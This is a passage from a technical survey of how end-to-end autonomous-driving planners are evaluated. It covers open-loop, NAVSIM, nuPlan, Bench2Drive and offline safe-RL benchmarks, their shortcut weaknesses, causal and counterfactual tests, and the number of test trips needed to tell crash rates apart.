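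When given blank images, VAD detected no objects, but its average error rose by only 9 centimetres. Most of the data is straight driving, so continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. The route command also helps because, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), most planners tested on nuScenes get it from the end point of the human's own path.

Li and colleagues added the last column because the two usual scores hardly penalise leaving the road. It shows a weakness of the network without cameras that the other columns don't show, but a plan that barely moves can also score well on it. When they set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still and hit the road edge in only 1.23% of cases. Improving one score can also worsen another. A correction step that moves UniAD's plans away from other road users cut collisions with them from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge collisions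 from 1.72% to 7.83%.

An average distance also hides rare failures. Suppose a planner misses a pedestrian and continues at 10 metres per second while the human driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Its planned position is off by 1.5, 6 and 13.5 metres after one, two and three seconds, an average of 7 metres. If this happens in one scene in a hundred, the overall L2 error rises by 0.07 metres, less than the difference between VAD and UniAD. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, found a similar insensitivity in a trained planner. They identified road users that influenced its plans but could not physically affect the car. Blocking that influence changed the nuScenes distance scores by less than 0.1 metres.

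*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) still considers open-loop testing useful because it is fast, and attributes its flaws to the choice of test scenes and scores. Later open-loop benchmarks changed both the scenes and the scores.

### Four seconds of replayed traffic

NAVSIM uses real sensor data but scores what would happen if the car followed the plan. The planner receives one moment of a recorded drive and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score:

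$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+5\,EP+2\,C}{12}.$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision (0.5 if it hits a static object), and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. TTC is 1 if the car's time to collision always stays above a minimum, and C is 1 if the ride is smooth. EP compares the car's progress with the progress PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, could safely make. Papers report the average score over all scenes, multiplied by 100.

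The formula penalises caution only lightly. A car that covers 80% of the possible distance loses about 8 points, and one that stays still on a clear road still scores 7/12, or about 58 out of 100. NAVSIM also does not count some collisions that are not the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary.

To make the shortcut from nuScenes less useful, the benchmark's designers removed scenes in which a car that keeps its speed and heading scores above 80. They also removed scenes in which the human scores below 80. The average score for keeping speed and heading fell from 79 to 22. The route command now comes from the lane map instead of the human's path. On the roughly 12,000 test scenes, a network given only the ego status scored 65.6, planners with cameras scored 83 to 84, and the human drivers scored 94.8.

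Version 2 adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multipliers, and lane keeping and further comfort terms to the average. It waives a penalty if the human driver committed the same violation (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026). It also adds a second four-second stage, which starts from artificial images of places the car might have reached. The final score multiplies the results of the two stages, so a planner that scores 70 in both gets 49 (*DriveFuture*, 2026). This is one reason version 2 scores are so much lower. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the second stage, found that the scores correlate strongly with those from eight-second closed-loop tests.

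### Closed-loop tests on nuPlan and Bench2Drive

In nuPlan, a policy drives a simulated car through recorded city scenes, usually for 15 seconds, and can replan ten times a second. It receives the true positions of other road users and a map, so the test does not cover perception. *CaRL* (2025) describes the score as a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, from 0 to 100, with a collision reducing it to zero.

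The other vehicles either replay their recordings or follow the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model. *NuPlan* (2021) acknowledged that replayed vehicles can run into the simulated car. The rule-based vehicles do brake, but *nuPlan-R* (2025) argues that they are not realistic enough and replaces them with learned ones.

Learned traffic can also behave unrealistically. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated car that doesn't react when the ego vehicle stops at a yellow light, and rear-ends it. A policy trained to avoid collisions in that simulator could learn not to stop. When they made the ego vehicle repeat its recorded path, the realism of one leading simulator fell noticeably in about a quarter of the scenes.

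The scores also depend on driving style. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that nuPlan's score rewards conservative driving and may rank a simple rule-based planner above one that drives like a human. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed scores above 92 with both replayed and reactive traffic, whereas the imitation model Diffusion Planner scores 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with reactive traffic. A gain of a few points, such as ICDP's, could therefore come from more cautious driving or from a better match with the simulated drivers.

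Closed-loop driving exposes a policy's reliance on the brake-indicator rule, but is less likely to expose reliance on the recorded drivers' habits. Each nuPlan test starts the car where the human driver was, so a car about to turn left is often already in the lane the human chose for the turn. A policy that infers its route from the lane can therefore pass the test.

Bench2Drive avoids recorded starts by placing the car in CARLA. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 types of traffic situation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give its driving score as

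$$DS=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i\prod_j p_{ij},$$

where RC is the percentage of the route completed and each p is a penalty for one violation: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. The success rate is stricter, because it counts only routes that the car finishes in time and without a violation.

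Small differences in driving score on Bench2Drive mean little, because the same model can vary by about 5 points between runs. Scores also depend on which of two versions of the scoring rules is used. One multiplies in a penalty for driving slowly, and the other reports speed separately. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds that the routes are only about 150 metres long and that models have seen the test towns in training. Bench2Drive is therefore a better test of reactions than of driving in new places.

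Wang and colleagues also compared scores across benchmarks. For seven planners, L2 error had no significant correlation with the driving score. For eight planners, the NAVSIM version 1 score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Progress was the best single predictor (0.83), while the collision term was a weak predictor (0.45), partly because all eight planners scored nearly perfectly on it. One planner, SafeDrive, had the best safety terms on NAVSIM but ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the scores they compared come from the version without those penalties, so the penalties cannot be the full explanation.

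### A planner that remembers the road but cannot see the traffic

Across eight planners, NAVSIM scores had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores, which suggests that NAVSIM could be an easier substitute for closed-loop testing. All eight planners used cameras, however, so the comparison could not show how much the NAVSIM score depends on observing current traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested this by replacing a planner's camera input with stored representations of the same place.

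MemoryDrivoR is a modified version of DrivoR, a planner that condenses its camera images into 64 lists of features, proposes several paths and picks the one it scores highest. In the test, MemoryDrivoR receives no images of the current scene. It retrieves up to ten memories from within 20 metres, each from a different drive. These memories are features that DrivoR's image encoder extracted from the training drives, stored with the car's position and heading. A small network compresses them, taking account of where each was recorded. The rest of the planner keeps DrivoR's design and gets some further training on the memories.

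Most of the memories come from several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show the lanes, the crossings and how busy the place tends to be, but not whether a pedestrian is crossing now or whether the light is red. The planner still receives its current ego status.

Besides the two main benchmarks, the table includes RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator that rebuilds scenes from NAVSIM. The last column covers tests with road users that were not in the recording.

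| Input | NAVSIM 1 | NAVSIM 2 | Bench2Drive driving score | RealEngine, closed loop | RealEngine, added road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and ego status | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 88.2 | 53.8 |
| Memories and ego status | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 72.3 | 28.1 |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 55.1 | 39.2 |
| Ego status only, simple network | 66.4 | 14.2 | – | – | – |

On NAVSIM version 1, replacing the view of the current scene with memories lowered the score by only 2.6 points. The collision term fell from 99.0 to 98.3 and progress from 90.0 to 86.0, so most of the loss came from driving more slowly. Using a detailed map instead of memories gave scores of 86.6 on version 1 and 40.8 on version 2. Memories score higher, probably because they also indicate how much traffic to expect.

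Löwens and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the ego status at the start of each scene, which comes from the human's driving. If the human has already begun to brake for a red light, the planner receives that deceleration, and its memory includes the crossing ahead. It then only has to keep braking for four seconds to score well. This is a new form of the brake-light problem, because the input contains the human's reaction to a hazard that the planner cannot detect. MemoryDrivoR also drives more slowly where traffic is often dense, which prevents many collisions in such a short test.

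The two planners scored about the same even in scenes that seem to require a reaction. In the 98 scenes from version 2 with a red light on the route, MemoryDrivoR scored 49.9 and DrivoR 50.3. In the 135 scenes from version 1 with a merging vehicle, MemoryDrivoR scored slightly higher.

Bench2Drive removes the clue by starting every route with the car at a standstill, and its routes last much longer than four seconds. Among the common types of situation, the gap in driving score was largest with pedestrians and cyclists, at 36 points. MemoryDrivoR still completed 21 of the 220 routes without a violation, including all five in which a car joins a motorway ahead, where slowing down before every merge is enough. The result slightly overstates how well the versions without cameras drive. They often stayed parked, so Löwens and colleagues made them select the path with the most progress, which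 raised MemoryDrivoR's score from 26.6 to 34.7.

RealEngine gives the clearest evidence for the explanation, although its basic comparison uses only 14 NAVSIM scenes. When each planner committed to one path, MemoryDrivoR scored 87.1 and DrivoR scored 86.6. When they replanned along the way over the same short period, MemoryDrivoR scored 72.3 and DrivoR scored 88.2. After the first step, the ego status reflects the planner's own driving rather than the human's. With added road users, MemoryDrivoR did worse than the version with neither cameras nor memories. Its memories of the road may have led it to drive further into obstacles that those memories could not contain.

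A longer test is not enough by itself to distinguish between models. On HUGSIM, another photorealistic simulator, MemoryDrivoR drove for up to 56 seconds and scored 32.2, close to DrivoR's 36.4. Löwens and colleagues suspect that HUGSIM's 12 mostly straight routes require too little interaction.

The ordinary, camera-based DrivoR's version 2 score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7 after Pittsburgh was removed from its training data, so its performance is unlikely to come from memorising test locations.

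These results suggest that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a camera-based planner takes traffic into account, though they do not show that DrivoR or any other such planner ignores it. CausalDrive scores 91.2 on version 1, almost the same as a planner that cannot detect other cars, and CausalVAD scores lower, at 87.2. Both methods may have reduced false correlations, but that improvement could raise their scores on this benchmark only slightly.

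### Reward and cost under a limit

Offline safe-learning methods usually compete on DSRL. Keswani and colleagues describe its nine driving tasks, which combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities in MetaDrive. A policy trains on recorded trips from one task and then drives in the same task in closed loop. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the two scores as

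$$\text{reward score}=\frac{R-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad \text{cost score}=\frac{C}{\kappa},$$

where R and C are the policy's average total reward and cost, r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task's data, and κ is the cost limit. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) The benchmark ranks the policies that stay within the limit by reward.

The average over all nine tasks differs from the three-task average given earlier.

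| Method | Reward score | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all trips | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| Cloning safe trips only | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.06 |

BCQ-Lagrangian's cost doubles from 1.01 when measured on the larger set of tasks, so whether a method looks nearly safe can depend on which tasks are used. CPQ stays far below the cost limit but earns less reward than the worst recorded trip.

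Each published score also averages over three cost limits, which for MetaDrive are 10, 20 and 40. Dividing by these limits, a policy that always incurs a cost of 15 gets 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. The policy counts as safe because this average is below 1, even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

Adding up different kinds of cost can hide more serious problems, as it did in the FUSION experiments. The next table uses FUSION's costs (1 for a collision, 0.02 per step for each km/h of speeding) with a limit of 10.

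| Hypothetical policy | Cost per trip | Cost score |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes every trip but drives 5 km/h too fast for 200 steps | 20 | 2.0 |
| Never speeds but crashes near the end of every trip | 1 | 0.1 |
| Never leaves the start | 0 | 0 |

Only the policy that arrives safely exceeds the limit. The reward score would be enough to identify the car that never moves, but not the car that crashes just before its destination, because that car has already earned most of its reward.

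DSRL has tools for making the training data harder, for example by relabelling some high-cost trips as having low cost and high reward, but they don't change the driving task. If dense traffic always accompanies one type of road in the recordings, it does so in the test as well, and the test doesn't penalize a policy for setting its speed by road type. FUSION's test was more demanding in this respect because it used denser traffic.

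### Estimating a policy's value from the log

A team without a trustworthy simulator might try to judge a new policy from recorded trips alone, which researchers call *off-policy evaluation*. The classic method gives more weight to trips on which the drivers happened to act as the new policy would. If π is the new policy, π_β the recorded drivers' policy and R_i the total reward of trip i, the estimate is

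$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big)R_i .$$

This weighting is correct if the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the drivers' choices and the outcome. On the icy road, it does not. Drivers in the log braked early half the time, so evaluating a policy that always brakes early gives those approaches a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 0. The estimates therefore equal the logged crash rates, 9.1% for always braking early and 4.9% for always braking late, which make late braking look safer when it is more dangerous.

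Offline training on this log would favour late braking, which would then score well in the evaluation. Holding out some trips for the evaluation does not help, because the ice is not recorded for those trips either. If the log recorded the ice, the weights would differ between icy and dry roads and the estimate would be correct.

Many teams instead train a network to predict the new policy's value, but this network learns from the same recordings and is subject to the same confounding. It can also repeat the policy's mistakes even when the log is complete. If it uses the policy's encoder, and that encoder represents the parked truck and the empty crossing the same way, the evaluation cannot distinguish them either. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* identifies inaccurate safety estimates as the main difficulty for value-based methods and suggests that they may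 explain why those methods swing between reckless and overly cautious behavior.

Long trips make the weighting method impractical even without confounding. If a policy makes 20 decisions on a trip and drivers made the same choice half the time at each one, only about one trip in a million matches the policy throughout, and that trip gets a weight of about a million. If the policy takes an action that no driver ever took, weighting can't estimate the outcome.

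The method is easiest to defend when a program drove the recorded trips and the log contains all of the program's inputs. Then no hidden cause can have influenced the program's choices, and engineers can calculate the behavior policy π_β exactly. When a person drove, engineers can't rule out hidden causes and have to estimate π_β.

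## Tests that change the scene and watch the driving

Removing a billboard from a traffic scene should not change a policy's plan, but putting a pedestrian in front of the car should. A tester can check both by changing only one thing in a scene and comparing the plans before and after. Both checks are necessary because a policy that never reacts would pass the billboard check, and one that brakes for everything would pass the pedestrian check. Gupta and colleagues' four Traffic-World scenarios and the false speeds given to CausalVAD were small tests of this kind.

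Such edits can expose crude shortcuts behind a high benchmark score. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so moving a traffic cone only means changing an entry in the list. The planner scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a record for a learned planner at the time. But when they moved some roadworks into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the roadworks were in its own lane. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign standing, it didn't react. It also planned its usual gentle lane change when the car was already too close for that to work. Gerstenecker and colleagues blame the training data, in which obstacles varied little and a rule-based driver changed lanes in much the same way every time.

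### Deleting vehicles that people called irrelevant

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large test of this kind, using recordings from Waymo's cars. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the car. A road user counted as causal if even one person marked it, because deleting a real influence by mistake would spoil the test. Even so, only 13% of road users counted as causal, and 24% of those were marked by only one person.

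The researchers then deleted the other road users and ran models that predict the Waymo car's path. Each model proposed six paths, and its error was the distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The deletions changed this error by 0.07 to 0.23 metres on average, or 25–38% of its original value. These averages use absolute changes, because many errors fell and would have cancelled out the rises. In most scenes the error hardly changed, but in a few it changed by more than a metre. In one of these, the model no longer predicted the right turn the car had made.

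It is hard to tell how much of this was reliance on irrelevant vehicles, because deleting most of the road users leaves a busy street almost empty, and a model may react to the emptiness. MultiPath++, one of the models, was less sensitive when Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were causal ones. Deleting the causal ones often lowered the error too. This shows a limit of the measure, since the recorded path may no longer be the right answer once the road users that influenced it are gone.

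### Letting physics decide

The audit by Guo and colleagues from June 2026, CADET, replaces the human labels with a rule. It blanks out one road user at a time inside a trained planner and measures how far the plan moves. Dividing by the largest such movement in the scene gives an influence I between 0 and 1. A second number, ρ, rates whether the road user could physically matter, based on its type, whether it is in or entering the car's path, and how soon it might collide. For a single scene, the score for suspicious reliance is

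$$I\,(1-\rho).$$

The audit flags scores above 0.5 and exempts any road user with a ρ of at least 0.6.

To check the audit, the researchers generated 400 artificial scenes and programmed a planner to brake needlessly for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only in sunshine. The mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and an average ρ of 0.06, which gives a score of about 0.79. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the audit scored 0.92. Flagging every influential object scored 0.50 because it also flagged real hazards. Flagging objects whose influence varied with the weather scored 0.14, partly because the mailboxes' influence, like that of the brake indicator in earlier sections, did not vary. The comparison somewhat favours the physical rule because the planted objects mostly stood beside the road, where ρ is low.

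In the audit, relevant road users influenced the planner SparseDrive 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average over 81 frames of real driving. The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame moved the plan by 0.048, about as much as an average relevant one (0.046). Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of occasional severe confusion. But they are comparing the largest of roughly 40 values per frame with an average, and the largest of 40 small, noisy values can be high by chance.

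### Questions about causes

Some newer driving models both plan a path and write an explanation. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two agree. Suppose a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian waiting at the crossing and a parked car. The light is *active*, because without it the car would be moving differently. The pedestrian is *dormant*, because they aren't affecting the car yet but could within half a second by stepping out. The parked car is a *distractor*.

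The benchmark, released in September 2026, has 7,285 questions about such scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. The 1,000 questions that change the scene, for example by supposing that the light had been red, also have a reference path. UniDrive-VLA, the most accurate model on the recorded scenes, was off by 0.68 metres on those scenes and by 2.90 metres when asked to plan for a changed scene.

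Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The test also describes the changes only in text, while the images still show the green light, so a model that ignores the text would fail even if it always braked for a real red light.

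In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five vision-language models on dashcam videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They also trained a second version of each model to write, before deciding, what would have happened without the cause of the accident. They then masked part of the video just before a collision. The table gives the share of decisions that changed for two of the models.

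| Model | Cause of accident masked | Irrelevant object masked | Background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| The same, with what-if reasoning | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 39.6% | 41.4% |
| The same, with what-if reasoning | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People who took the same test changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked, whereas the models changed theirs about equally often whatever was masked. Running the models twice on each unedited video would show how many of their changes were random.

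The reasoning did increase caution. Qwen2.5-VL-3B stopped or slowed down in 69% of accident-free videos with it and 25% without it. Oh and Lee also tested ordinary driving, using recordings in which the human moved at least half a metre sideways. A model trained with what-if reasoning planned such a movement in 5.6% of these recordings, compared with 18.9% for a model trained without it. Most recorded driving is straight, so planning fewer sideways movements can lower the average error and look like better understanding.

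### Who decides what is a cause?

These tests all depend on someone's judgment of what matters, and they can go wrong in different ways. For a queue of five cars, Roelofs and colleagues had labellers mark only the car directly ahead, although braking at the front eventually affects every car behind. Deleting the front car then leaves the next one braking for no visible reason. The same paper points out that deleting road users one at a time can also mislead. If two pedestrians block the road, removing either one changes nothing, so a planner that correctly stops for both would seem to ignore each.

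A geometric rule is consistent but misses indirect warnings. CADET gives a rating near zero to road users behind the car or well off to the side, which could include an approaching ambulance or a police officer signalling from the pavement. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also uses geometry to choose which vehicle to make dangerous. For crossing traffic, it divides the relative speed by the difference in arrival times plus half a second, so a vehicle with a relative speed of 10 metres per second and a one-second difference in arrival times scores 6.7. Changing the behaviour of the highest-scoring vehicle raised the collision rate in longer simulations to 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier method. This is useful for creating hard test scenes, but a high score doesn't prove that the vehicle's behaviour had kept the original scene safe.

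Language models' annotations are unreliable without human review. Chembu and colleagues had a language model draft the causal graph of each scene, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the drafts, most often because the model had listed a distractor as a cause. After the review, a check of 365 questions found errors in 0.82%. Oh and Lee had people check 100 of their machine-made annotations, and 14 were unusable. They report the same trends on the other 86 videos, but one of the five models became worse, rather than better, at recognising when to stop on those videos. The percentages imply that only nine of the 86 called for a stop.

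Image edits can also mislead, because the plan may change only because the edited image looks unnatural. A masked patch is unlike anything in the training data, and a deleted car may leave its shadow behind. Oh and Lee also masked parts of the background for comparison, which gives a rough measure of this effect. Editing a list of objects instead of the image avoids the problem but doesn't test perception.

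Another mistake is to use the same rule in the method and in the test. Guo and colleagues made a planner ignore every object with a low ρ, then deleted those same objects to see whether the plan was stable. The planner ignored 67% of all objects and still got a perfect score, because deleting objects it already ignored could not change its plan. Their better version of the test inserts new irrelevant objects that no earlier step has rated.

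### A possible future or the same episode?

Driving world models seem to offer another way to change one thing at a time, since they take camera footage and a new action for the car and generate video of what might follow. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) explains why this video generally doesn't show what would have happened, although developers often present it that way.

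Suppose that in a recording another car pulls out of a side street, and a tester asks what would have happened had the ego vehicle accelerated. Over the next second the other car would have pulled out anyway. But the world model receives only the footage before that moment and the new action. If cars pull out in 10% of similar situations, even a perfect model will show one in only about 10% of its videos. Write H for the earlier footage, F⁺ for the rest of the recording, a′ for the new action and Y for the footage that follows. The model estimates the first of these probabilities, and the tester wants the second:

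$$p(Y\mid H,a')\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^{+}).$$

The second requires inferring from the whole recording what state the world was in, replacing the action, and predicting forward from that state.

No real recording shows both outcomes, so the researchers ran the same scripted scenes three times in CARLA: with the original action, with the new action, and with the new action but without the event. This gave 186 cases, each requiring a one-second prediction. A generated video scored 1 if it matched the true outcome and 0 if it matched the run without the event. Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers projected what the recording showed into the new camera position and had the same models fill in the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. The score is a loose measure, because evidence from a different episode with a similar event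 still gave 0.62 to 0.64. The simulated images also differed from those in the two models' training data.

The difference matters less for estimating how often a policy crashes overall, because that requires many possible futures, which these models produce. The models must still be accurate, and the recorded actions must not carry information about hidden causes. If drivers braked for a cyclist that the log omits, a world model can learn that braking leads to near misses.

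A generated video of one possible future can't show whether a new policy would have avoided a particular recorded crash, because the hazard may never appear and the policy would then get credit for avoiding it. When two policies are compared in separately generated futures, one may also do better only because its future was easier. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem with world models that start from an observed episode and keep its randomness fixed. These models were easier to learn than ordinary world models when the surroundings were harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions.

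Even when the episode is kept fixed, other road users should repeat their movements only briefly, because after a second or so they would respond to what the car does differently. A conventional simulator can handle this by starting several policies from the same situation and letting the traffic react. *BranchDrive* (2026) provides simulated outcomes of this kind, grouped by decision point.

### A decisive test for causal representations

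None of these tests compares two otherwise identical policies trained offline, one with a causal representation and one without. A decisive test would plant a false correlation in the training log, so that nobody has to judge afterwards what is causal.

For example, researchers could take simulated trips and add a roadside lamp to the recorded bird's-eye view. A program would light the lamp in 95% of the moments when a hazard ahead requires braking, and in 5% of the others. Nothing in the simulator would respond to it. Since the lamp goes in after the trips are over, the driving, rewards and costs stay exactly the same. Three policies would then train on these trips:

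- the full causal method
- the same network without the causal term, with the encoder still trained by the remaining losses
- that reduced network with the lamp removed from its input, in training and in the test

The third policy shows how well the network can drive when it cannot make this mistake. The encoder in FUSION's version without the bisimulation term may have been untrained, so training the second policy's encoder avoids that doubt.

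The closed-loop test would have three conditions: the lamp keeps its 95% and 5% rates, lights half the time regardless of hazards, or has the two rates reversed. A policy that relies on the lamp would drive well in the first condition, but in the third it would brake on clear roads and drive on towards hazards.

| Result when the correlation reverses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the version without the causal term gets worse | The causal term reduced reliance on the lamp |
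| Both versions get worse | The causal term did not prevent the confusion |
| Neither gets worse | The lamp was too weak a temptation to test the method |
| The full method stays steady but drives worse than the policy without the lamp | The causal term also discarded useful information, or made training harder |

Tests should vary the strength of the planted link. If the link holds 100% of the time, the log has no exceptions, so a failure reveals little about the method. Tests of methods that compare environments also need two logs, one in which the link holds, say, 90% of the time in one batch and 99% in another, and one in which it is equally strong in both. The second log is harder, as in the mailbox example.

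A lamp tests only one kind of false correlation, between a relevant feature and an irrelevant one. Ding and colleagues distinguish this from correlations between two relevant features, such as road type and traffic density. An encoder cannot solve this second problem by dropping either feature, because both are relevant. To create this second kind of correlation, researchers would select trips in which dense traffic occurs only on city streets, then test on crowded motorways.

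Evaluations should report crashes per trip and per kilometre separately from speeding, road departures and trips that run out of time. Otherwise a policy could appear safer just because it drives a little slower or hardly moves. Switching the lamp on or off at single moments, and removing the hazard in a separate test, would show whether the policy brakes in response to the lamp or the hazard.

Earlier studies cover parts of this design. Ding and colleagues reversed known correlations in CARLA, but their agents learned online. Gupta and colleagues trained offline with a planted signal, but in a small grid without a cost limit. Bica and colleagues planted false features in demonstrations, but not in driving. CADET used artificial scenes, but its planner's habits were programmed rather than learned. As of early December 2026, no study seems to have combined offline training, a cost limit, closed-loop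 driving and a planted correlation.

### How many trips the test needs

Crashes are rare enough that small tests can easily miss a large relative difference. If two methods crash on shares p₁ and p₂ of their trips, the usual approximation for the number of independent trips per method is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For crash rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trips.

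| Crash rates to tell apart | Trips per method |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Bench2Drive's 220 routes are therefore enough for the first row only. The lamp test needs only seven sets of trips, because the policy without the lamp drives the same way in all three conditions. At 2,300 trips per set, that is about 16,000 trips.

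Showing that the causal term helps specifically when the correlation reverses takes more trips. If both versions crash on 1% of trips when the correlation is kept, but the version without the causal term crashes on 2% when it is reversed while the other stays at 1%, the comparison needs about 3,900 trips per version in each condition. Using the same roads and starting traffic for both versions can reduce these numbers. In the best case, where the safer version crashes only in scenes where the other also crashes, about 800 shared scenes are enough to tell a 1% crash rate from a 2% one.

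More test trips cannot make up for too few training runs, because two networks trained the same way from different random starting points may crash at different rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting an average difference of one point between two methods takes about 16 training runs per method, even with unlimited test trips.
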